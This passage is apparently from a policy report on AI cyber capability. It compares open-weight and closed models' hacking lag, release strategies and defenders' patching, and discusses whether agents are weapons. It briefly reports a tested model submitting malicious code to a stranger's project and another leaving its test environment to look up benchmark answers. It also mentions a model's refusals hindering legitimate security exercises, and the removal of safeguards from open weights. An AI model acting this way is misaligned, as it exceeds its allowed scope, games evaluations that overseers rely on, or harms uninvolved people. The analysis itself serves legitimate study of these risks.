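| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on the range | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| | | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One task that both models always solved | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
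| | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

At these prices, $1,000 pays for 11 runs with Opus, 21 with GLM-5.2 or 840 with V4-Pro. More runs help only if the model sometimes succeeds, so V4-Pro's low price is more useful for trying easy attacks on many targets than for getting through one difficult network. The figures use the developers' list prices, but AISI ran the open-weight models through other hosts, so real costs may differ.

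AISI cautions that the range had no active defenders or security tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It has only a few ranges, so it trusts the range result less than the narrow-task result. It also cannot tell whether a stalled model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. A criminal with some expertise could help with either problem, since people in Yu and colleagues' trial got an agent further into a network than it went alone. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The results also do not cover biology.

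The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately. CAISI judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

### How fast closed models improve

The same lag in months means a bigger difference in ability when closed models are improving faster. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* measures their progress by the length of the narrow tasks they can complete 80% of the time. A task's length is the estimated time a human expert would need to complete it. Sonnet 4.5 reached that success rate on 16-minute tasks.

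In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above even the faster trend, and AISI does not know whether their results were a one-time jump or the start of a new trend. METR's figures for general software tasks imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

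If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, a closed model four months ahead of open-weight models can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long, and one seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the length doubled every three months, the same leads would mean tasks about 2.5 and 5 times as long. The difference in ability could therefore grow even if open-weight models stayed the same number of months behind.

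The trend before Mythos Preview does not depend on any single model, because the estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever one is left out. AISI's measurements of the newest models are much less reliable, because only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. On the ranges, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in three of ten.

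### Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, shortly before its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 of the range "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. K3 completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven.

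The institutes also used ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never managed to run an attacker's own code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

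Five months later, another Moonshot model did much better. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October and made downloadable in November, with Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June. The two performed about equally on three new, more secure ranges. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that K3.1 Pro completed a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also completed a harder version once, while Mythos 5 came close. These results suggest the models are comparable, but there were too few attempts to conclude that K3.1 Pro is better. Each successful attack by K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

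Neither model completed the hardest range, "Zero Energy", which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had both completed. Closed models were therefore still ahead, and AISI says the gap has "broadly held". If it continues to hold, the best closed models of December 2026 will have downloadable equivalents between April and July 2027. According to Martin, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects this in 2027.

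In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, this result means an open-weight model reached Mythos Preview's level in about seven months, close to the low end of that range.

Unintended harm is also a concern, because anyone can now download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's project. Similar skill doesn't mean K3.1 Pro is equally likely to attack strangers, but Moonshot's previous model left a test environment in August to find a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

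Few people can run K3.1 Pro on their own machines, because it has nearly three trillion parameters. Most will have to rent computing power, so a hosting company could still notice misuse. Similar abilities reach home computers later. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for a consumer graphics card take a year or less to match the best models.

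### Why the estimates differ

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind on hacking. It used an index that combines several hacking tests, and GLM-5.3 scored highest among open-weight models.

| Assessment | Open-weight model | Test | Distance from closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 32-step range | Just under 7 months |
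| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 32-step range | Step 17, compared with 28.5 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Index of hacking tests | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Three new ranges | Level with a model from June |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best at the time | Index of general ability | 4 months on average |

The joint assessment of Kimi K3 is compatible with a lag of a few months, although it sounds more reassuring. AISI's July comparison measured the age of the equally good closed model, not K3's distance from the best closed models of the day, as the joint assessment did. Those models had just improved sharply, so being a few months behind meant being much worse. The joint assessment also used only a small set of tests because of the way Moonshot hosted K3.

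Open-weight models also lag further in hacking than in general ability. Distillation (training a model on another model's answers) could be part of the reason. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and The Decoder argues that K3's weak hacking results fit the accusation. Fable passes risky requests to an older model, so a model trained on its answers would learn relatively little about hacking. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and K3.1 Pro's results show that any such handicap did not last.

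Tests that are too easy can also hide differences between models, which tends to make the lag look too short. For example, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview seemed close until harder tests revealed a large gap.

The date of measurement can also change the estimated lag by months. The lag is shortest on the day a strong open-weight model comes out and grows until a better one replaces it, so a model that comes out four months behind will be seven months behind if nothing better appears for three months. The release date can also be ambiguous, because a developer may launch a model as a service before publishing its weights. Moonshot planned a gap of up to 12 days for K3.1 Pro.

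All these figures are compatible with a typical lag of about half a year for hacking. A developer that relies on the lag to protect the public should plan for about four months, because defenders would be unprepared if they expected longer and one of the shorter estimates proved correct. There is no comparable measurement for biology.

### Why a release cannot be undone

All the measures a host can use against misuse require control over access, as AISI points out, so publishing the weights permanently ends them.

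A downloaded model keeps its trained refusals, but they offer weak protection because they are stored in the same weights as the rest of its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed.

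Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the Binary* cites research in which further training for a harmless purpose made models less safe, and standard tests often missed the change. A company that adapts a model to its own paperwork could therefore make its agent less careful without knowing it. Licence terms also do not reliably prevent misuse. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for military purposes.

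Some open-weight models rarely refuse risky tasks in the first place. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test. K3.1 Pro also refused none of AISI's tasks in December.

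SaferAI's result shows a clear difference in safeguards, but Opus's refusals would also have hindered a security professional running the same exercises for a good reason. Closed models are not secure either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to defeat the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro across many kinds of request, though those companies can at least fix the weaknesses for all their users.

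The most important safety work on an open-weight model therefore has to happen before release. The developer can find out how dangerous others could make the model and try to keep dangerous skills out of it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the model further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, OpenAI used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. The hacking tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, which are practice puzzles with a hidden piece of data to find. OpenAI then compared the results with those of other companies' open-weight models and of closed models.

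Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy calls "High" in both fields. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing it would cause limited net new harm, and OpenAI published the weights.

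This is a much better test than asking the unmodified model dangerous questions and counting its refusals, because it accounts for attackers removing the safeguards. But it can only estimate the worst case using the methods available at the time, and later methods may draw more capability from the same weights.

Petropoulos and colleagues object that the approach is "based on a moving target", depends on the company's internal rules and has no outside oversight. If each developer only has to show that its model adds little to those already available, every release moves the baseline for the next, and small additions can build up. Careless developers can raise the baseline too. Within weeks of gpt-oss, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

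The objection is only partly fair to OpenAI, because its "High" threshold stays fixed unless the company changes it. But OpenAI both sets the threshold and judges whether its own model has reached it. The comparison with existing models is still necessary, since it is the only way to estimate marginal risk. A simple remedy would be to report two comparisons, one with the best open-weight model available at the time and one with a reference model that never changes. An outside body could choose the reference model and check the results.

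### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data and practice exercises but kept general programming. The company said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, and Constantin gives the scores:

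| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the unfiltered version's success rate was about 57 percentage points higher than K3's, and filtering removed only about a sixth of that gain.

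One probable reason is that hacking overlaps heavily with ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to keep. An agent that is good at understanding and repairing complicated software has already learned much of what it needs to break it. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. K3.1 Pro also probably kept whatever K3 already knew about hacking, since Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with a lot of additional training.

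Filtering still has an advantage over refusals, which leave the model's skill intact. Because filtering weakens the skill itself, an attacker has to supply the missing training. How much work that would take is unclear without a worst-case test like OpenAI's. Filtering may work better in biology than in hacking, because detailed knowledge of pathogens overlaps less with what most users need.

The scores illustrate the moving baseline. The released model did not beat DeepSeek's open-weight model on Moonshot's test, though the unfiltered version would have, so by that standard the release added nothing new. Yet it solved more than twice as many tasks as the model Moonshot had released three months earlier. On AISI's ranges, the release did add something even compared with other open-weight models, because AISI calls K3.1 Pro the first of them to match Mythos 5 there. A company can too easily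 find that its model adds nothing if it chooses both the test and the model to compare it with.

### Full release, staged release, vetted access or withholding

*Beyond the Binary* rejects a simple choice between open and closed, and argues that a model should become more open as evidence of its safety improves. It discusses several forms of access, which differ most in what the developer can still do afterwards:

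| Option | Who gets what | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Anyone can download the weights | Nothing about copies already made |
| Staged release | Selected users first, the public later | Everything the early users have not downloaded, until full release |
| Vetted download | Approved researchers get the weights | Who else gets them, unless someone leaks a copy |
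| Vetted use in a sandbox | Approved users work with the model but never hold the weights | Access, monitoring and corrections |
| Withholding | Nobody outside the developer | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |

*Beyond the Binary* considers full release appropriate for most models. It would reserve vetted downloads for models that exceed a safety threshold but have a clear scientific benefit, and compares this with medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give sensitive records only to approved researchers. The comparison is imperfect because a leaked medical record harms the people in it, while a leaked model could help attackers anywhere. A sandbox, an isolated environment that a host controls, is therefore safer. It still allows many experiments, but is less useful to researchers who need to examine or change the weights themselves. Both forms of vetted access also cost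 money to run, and are likely to disadvantage the users least able to travel or produce credentials.

Z.ai tried a staged release in August 2026. It delayed GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Vetted security partners evaluated the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a permissive licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no end date for this requirement.

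The two-week delay added only about 7% to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. Z.ai said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its controls, but downloaders can remove many of those. Most of the lasting benefit probably came from the partners' early access, which could have helped them find flaws before attackers had the same tool. A longer delay would have extended this adaptation buffer with little inconvenience to most users, who could have used the model through Z.ai's service in the meantime.

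How long a delay should last depends on what it might prevent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a release would bring $10 million of benefits a month and has a 5% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. A three-month delay costs $30 million. If it gives the developer a 50% chance of discovering the danger and stopping the release, it prevents an expected $25 million of harm, so it is not quite worth it. If the chance of harm is 10%, the delay prevents an expected $50 million and is worth it. These figures leave out a further advantage of delay, which is that the developer can end it at any time but can never reverse a release.

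*Beyond the Binary* accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without them. In the meantime, it suggests that developers who believe in openness could help people make better use of existing open-weight models instead of always releasing stronger ones. This makes sense for public benefit, but companies would have to give up a competitive advantage. The paper also leaves government institutes and specialists to set the thresholds between the levels, so developers cannot yet use it to determine which option a particular model needs.

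Any option short of full release works much better if other developers adopt it too. For example, developers might limit a model to vetted users if it can complete a realistic attack on a company network without help, as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro did in AISI's tests. But if only Moonshot had withheld its weights, attackers could still have downloaded DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which scored higher on Moonshot's own test. Withholding K3.1 Pro would have prevented only the harm that attackers could not cause equally well with V4.1-Flash. Applying the same threshold to both companies could have prevented more.

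## Whether defenders can keep pace

A software maker can run the same agent an attacker would use, and can start before its product goes on sale. Whether wider access to agents leaves people less safe therefore depends partly on the offence-defence balance, or how hard it is to attack something compared with protecting it. Scholars of international relations use the idea to judge how likely states are to fight. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (Corsi, Kilian and Mallah, 2024) applies it to AI by comparing how easily each side can build and use its tools, how well the tools work, and how they affect society.

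The balance between attackers and defenders depends on more than the agent. An agent that searches a program for flaws does the same work whether its user plans to repair them or to break in. Corsi and colleagues add that one AI system can favour attackers in one field and defenders in another. Like Krishnan, they think attacking is often easier than defending. But software makers can usually see more of their own code than an attacker can, and once everyone has installed a repair, no attacker can use that flaw.

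### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

Defenders have to find a flaw, write a fix, distribute it and install it. Agents help most with finding flaws. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. But somebody has to check that each finding is real. By October 2026, Anthropic had collected more than 29,000 possible flaws in six months, and people had reviewed about 6,000 of them. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years.

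Agents also help companies a lot with fixing their own code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software is slower to repair because its maintainers are often volunteers, who have to understand each report and make sure the fix does not break anything else. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

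Distribution depends more on how a software maker organises its releases. Microsoft released more than 600 fixes in July 2026, a record, according to Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026). The fixes are good for security, but they also give every Microsoft customer more updates to test.

Agents help defenders least with installing updates. Ee and Kraprayoon point out in *Beyond Glasswing* (2026) that administrators have to test updates while keeping their systems running, and that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted airports around the world in 2024. An agent can list the machines that need an update, but it can't make a hospital scanner available for updating when patients are waiting to use it.

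### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Anthropic (2026) reported then that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Goldstein, in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, mentions one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Even Anthropic engineers with no security training could ask the model in the evening for a way to exploit a flaw and have a working one the next morning. Earlier automated tools had also found flaws, but turning a flaw into an attack usually took an expert.

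Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to the model so they could fix their software before others had a similar model. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also committed $100 million in credits for using the model.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison was not controlled, and Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

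Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers examined 1,752 that the model had rated high or critical in severity and confirmed that 91% were real, but they agreed with the rating for only 62%. By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had fixed 75.

#### Who was left out

The first partners were mostly large American technology companies. Anthropic's rival OpenAI was not among them, but it runs its own programme that gives approved defenders access to its hacking models. Ee and Kraprayoon worry more about hospitals, utilities and port authorities, which often run old systems and spend too little on security. These organisations could manage with weak security while skilled attackers were scarce, but cheap agents might make them worth attacking.

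Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries on 2 June, including some in power, water and healthcare, according to the reference site mythos.one, which cites Anthropic's announcement. That was an improvement, but 200 organisations are still a tiny share of those at risk.

Access to the model would also not solve a typical hospital's problem. A hospital buys most of its software, so it has to wait for the supplier's fix and then find staff to install it. Ee and Kraprayoon therefore want governments to decide which services need help first, pay for tools that suit those services, and send engineers to work inside them. One American programme is already spending more than $40 million on tools that find and patch flaws in hospital systems. But Aspen Digital, a technology policy group, argues that the US government has prioritised restricting models over helping essential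 services defend themselves.

#### How many fixes?

On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had told 680 open-source projects about 5,087 flaws and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. A critical report by the security company VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public list of individual flaws, out of 37,966 findings. VulnCheck also found that Anthropic's total number of findings had grown by almost 12,000 since early September, while the list showed only 15 more fixes.

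The low figure probably makes the project look worse than it is. Anthropic updates the list only occasionally, and its separate total of known fixes rose much faster, reaching 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), an increase of 208 in about two months. Neither count includes the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Mozilla alone fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than Anthropic's list records for all open-source projects combined.

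The critics are right that the project has shifted work onto maintainers. At their request, Anthropic now sends some projects reports that no person has checked. Poireault (2026) writes in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had examined, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. This is only one project, but if such results are common, maintainers will lose much of the time that the agents were supposed to save them.

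VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low number is weak evidence either way, because we would expect it whether the project gets flaws fixed before attackers learn of them or finds flaws nobody wants to exploit.

Security expert Bruce Schneier doubts that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than other models. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, written in June, Schneier (2026) complains that Anthropic expects people to trust its figures without seeing the details. Epoch AI (2026) has since counted about 1,550 high and critical flaws published by major organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. This confirms that discovery has sped up, but not that one model caused the increase.

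### When a fix reveals the flaw

A published fix shows attackers where the flaw was, but using that information used to take time and rare expertise. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit after publication. In June 2026, Anthropic found that leading models had largely removed the need for such expertise, although attackers still had to find targets, reach them and avoid detection.

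An open-weight model can now do this work too. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI study of GLM-5.3. Using only information available at the time, the model produced a working attack on each of six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack took less than two days and cost about $1,000 in computing, though the team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research in total. The team spent about as much on Google Chrome without success.

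Slow patching had seemed a minor problem for browsers because they update often. The study shows that frequent updates may no longer be enough, since some fixes were public before any user could install them. Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and then ship them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but an attacker who needs two days can strike before the next update. The team does not say whether attackers or defenders gain more overall.

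Keeping a fix private may not be enough if word of the flaw gets out. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source developer whose agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it concerned. Open-source projects often discuss a flaw within a limited group before publishing the fix, so they may have to share less or work faster.

### The precedent of older flaw-finding tools

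Kapoor and Narayanan are encouraged by earlier tools that searched for flaws automatically. One common type, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and records which ones make it crash. Attackers could use these tools just as easily, but the tools ended up helping defenders because software makers ran them on their own products and fixed the flaws they found. Google's OSS-Fuzz runs fuzzers on important open-source projects. Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a free service that uses AI models to search for flaws, chooses projects by similar criteria.

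The comparison works well for new software. A developer who runs an agent before release can remove flaws that customers would otherwise have to patch, and a well-staffed project can fix hundreds at once, as Firefox did. If developers remove flaws faster than they introduce them, attackers will eventually have fewer to find. Anthropic expects this in the long run but warns of a dangerous period before then.

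The comparison with fuzzers works less well for software already in use. A fuzzer could find a crash, but an attacker still needed skill to turn that crash into a break-in, which gave defenders time. Agents can do much of that work too. A fuzzer also records the input that caused the crash, so a maintainer can reproduce it, whereas an AI model's report may describe a flaw that doesn't exist. Whichever tool finds a flaw, operators such as water companies still have to install the update that fixes it.

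The precedent is therefore a good reason to expect safer software in the long run, but not to expect old systems to be safe in the meantime.

### A timing example

Suppose defenders get a new model six months before attackers have anything as good, and they find a flaw on the first day. The fix takes two months to write, and slow organisations take another seven to install it. They are safe after nine months, but attackers can find the flaw after six, so slow organisations are exposed for three months. An organisation that installs the fix within a month is safe three months before attackers can find the flaw.

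The table changes one part of the example at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Change | Attackers ready | Slow organisations safe | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Month 9 | 3 months |
| Fix takes one month to write | Month 6 | Month 8 | 2 months |
| Installation takes three months | Month 6 | Month 5 | None |
| Capability spreads three months later | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |
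| Report waits four months for review | Month 6 | Month 13 | 7 months |
| Attackers work from the published fix | Month 2 | Month 9 | About 7 months |

Installation takes the longest in this example, so it offers the most room for improvement. Even if an agent wrote the fix in a day, slow organisations would still be exposed for about a month.

The last row is the most worrying for supporters of delay. If attackers can work from a published fix using a weaker model they already have, withholding the strongest model doesn't shorten the time that unpatched machines are exposed. Delay still protects machines from attacks on unpublished flaws, but once a fix is public, defenders can only reduce the risk by installing it faster or using another barrier, such as disconnecting the machine from the internet.

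In August 2026, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some of the signers sell AI or security services and could profit from the alarm. The warning is still reasonable, because open-weight models have recently been about half a year behind the leading models at hacking.

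### Withholding a discovery while defences move

Defenders can sometimes prepare without revealing what is wrong. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a few lines of code will not remove them. The companies told the US government first, and have not published their methods or said exactly when they made the discoveries. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the newer post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers, do not share the weaknesses.

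Anthropic had acted differently in July, when it published improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Those results affected no system in use, so publishing them let other experts check them at little risk. The December findings concern cryptography that people already rely on.

Withholding makes more sense here than for most software flaws because a replacement already exists, though defenders still have to distribute and install it. Advice to adopt the new standards also reveals much less than an ordinary patch, because it applies to a wide range of older cryptography and does not show where the weakness is. In July, Willison (2026) quoted cryptographer Matthew Green's view that AI became good at breaking codes at almost the best possible time, since the move to new standards was already under way, unless AI defeats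 the new methods too.

Because the findings are secret, outsiders cannot check them, and an organisation that cannot replace everything at once does not know what to replace first. Nobody can say how long the secret will last, because other researchers know from the announcement that there is something to find, and since two companies found weaknesses separately, a third might too.

Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. Smaller organisations may have to wait for their suppliers. If the weaknesses affect encryption, moving will not protect messages that someone has already copied, because the thief can try to decrypt them later.

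### Fraud has no patch

A software maker can fix a flaw on millions of computers with one update, but there is no comparable fix for people's trust in a convincing stranger. A fraudster whose story stops working can try a new one the next day. Defenders therefore have to keep catching new versions of the same deception, often as the victim is sending money.

Banks have an advantage at that point because they can watch every payment from one place, without waiting for customers to install anything. At one Glasswing partner bank, Mythos Preview helped staff stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone broke into a customer's email and made deceptive phone calls. This one case does not show how often AI catches such transfers or how many legitimate ones it would delay.

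Honest payments vastly outnumber fraudulent ones, so even a fairly accurate detection system can stop far more honest payments than frauds. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 out of a million transfers are fraudulent. A system that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly stops 1% of the honest transfers will stop 90 frauds and about 10,000 honest payments, so fewer than one in 100 stopped payments will be fraudulent. If a better system catches as many frauds but wrongly stops only 0.1% of honest transfers, the share rises to about one in 12, and staff have far fewer cases to check. Better AI could help defenders a great deal by reducing these errors, even if it never makes customers harder to fool.

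Payment checks are less useful when each payment looks normal. Users of the Chinese studio's dating apps bought credits to message invented personas, and a bank could easily mistake those purchases for ordinary spending. Anthropic discovered the scheme because the studio used Claude to write the personas' messages. If the studio had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no AI company would have seen the messages.

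## Whether "weapon" is an accurate word for an agent

Mozilla and a criminal gang could run the same model on the same Firefox code, Mozilla to repair the flaws and the gang to exploit them. Krishnan compares such a model to a nuclear bomb, while most of its users would call it a tool. Much of this disagreement arises because calling something a weapon can mean any of four things:

1. Its makers designed it to harm.
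2. It can cause serious harm.
3. Someone is using it to harm.
4. Governments should control its spread.

A missile is usually designed to do harm, able to cause serious damage, used to do harm, and restricted by governments. People rarely need to separate these four properties, but each can be present without the others. The unrestricted chatbots that Hughes and colleagues found on sale to criminals had a harmful purpose but little ability. A family car can kill people in a crowd, although it wasn't designed to and few people want to restrict who can buy one. A blackmailer may type threats in a word processor, which isn't designed for harm and can do little damage by itself. Governments have controlled the export of encryption software, although it injures nobody.

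People can also use a product in ways its maker does not want. *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) points out that Toyota's pick-up trucks became the favourite vehicles of the terrorist group ISIS. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, opposes any use of its products as weapons, yet fighters have used them on a massive scale in Ukraine.

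### Weapons, means and methods of warfare

The law of armed conflict has no agreed definition of a weapon. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that lawyers widely understand a weapon as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which are acts of violence against an adversary. A means of warfare is equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is the way a force uses weapons or means, such as sending drones in swarms.

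Buchan considers Israel's Iron Dome a weapon system because it identifies incoming rockets and fires at them in one continuous process. Lavender, which Israel used to mark suspected militants as possible targets, is a means of warfare even though people made the final decisions. Software that a military aircraft uses only for navigation is neither. By the same reasoning, an office agent would not become a weapon if an army used it to book trains, but it would probably become a means of warfare if officers used it to propose targets.

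Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to review new weapons, means and methods of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit their use in some or all circumstances. In its guide in *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I*, the International Committee of the Red Cross says the duty also covers weapons bought off the shelf and modified existing weapons. A reviewer considers the "normal or expected use" and need not foresee every misuse, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A weapon can pass the review, so calling something a weapon in this sense does not imply that governments should ban it.

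These reviews cover few of the agents that people worry about. The duty to conduct them falls on states, not on developers or criminals. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) says that civilian software needs a review when a state acquires it for use in conflict, but cyber tools intended for use below the level of armed conflict do not. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, yet Buchan cites a count of fewer than 20 countries known to conduct reviews. The United States has not joined, but it reviews weapons as a matter of policy. It does not review means of warfare more generally, and its military manual says that not all cyber capabilities are weapons.

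Lawyers also disagree about damage to data. Suppose an army's agent wipes the computers at an enemy headquarters, and the staff restore everything from backups within a day. Some states would call this an attack. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 is a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations. According to the Lieber Institute's *Gaps and Seams in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), most of the experts behind the manual would count the loss of function as damage only if repairing it required new physical parts. On that view, the agent might not be a weapon even though a military used it against an enemy.

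### Export law and dual-use goods

Export officials can control a product without deciding whether it is a weapon. BIS's *“Dual use” and other types of items subject to the EAR*, part of the US export rules, describes a dual-use item as one that has civil uses as well as uses in the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. The rules also cover purely civilian items.

The European Union controls exports both by listing items and by considering how buyers will use them. According to a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal website, even an unlisted dual-use item needs an export permit if it is intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Surveillance technology needs one if buyers are likely to use it for internal repression. The peace research institute SIPRI (2021) notes that such controls also capture many harmless exports, including software for self-driving cars. A product's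 place on a control list is therefore evidence that officials see a risk in its spread, but does not make it a weapon.

### From cyber weapons to AI weaponisation

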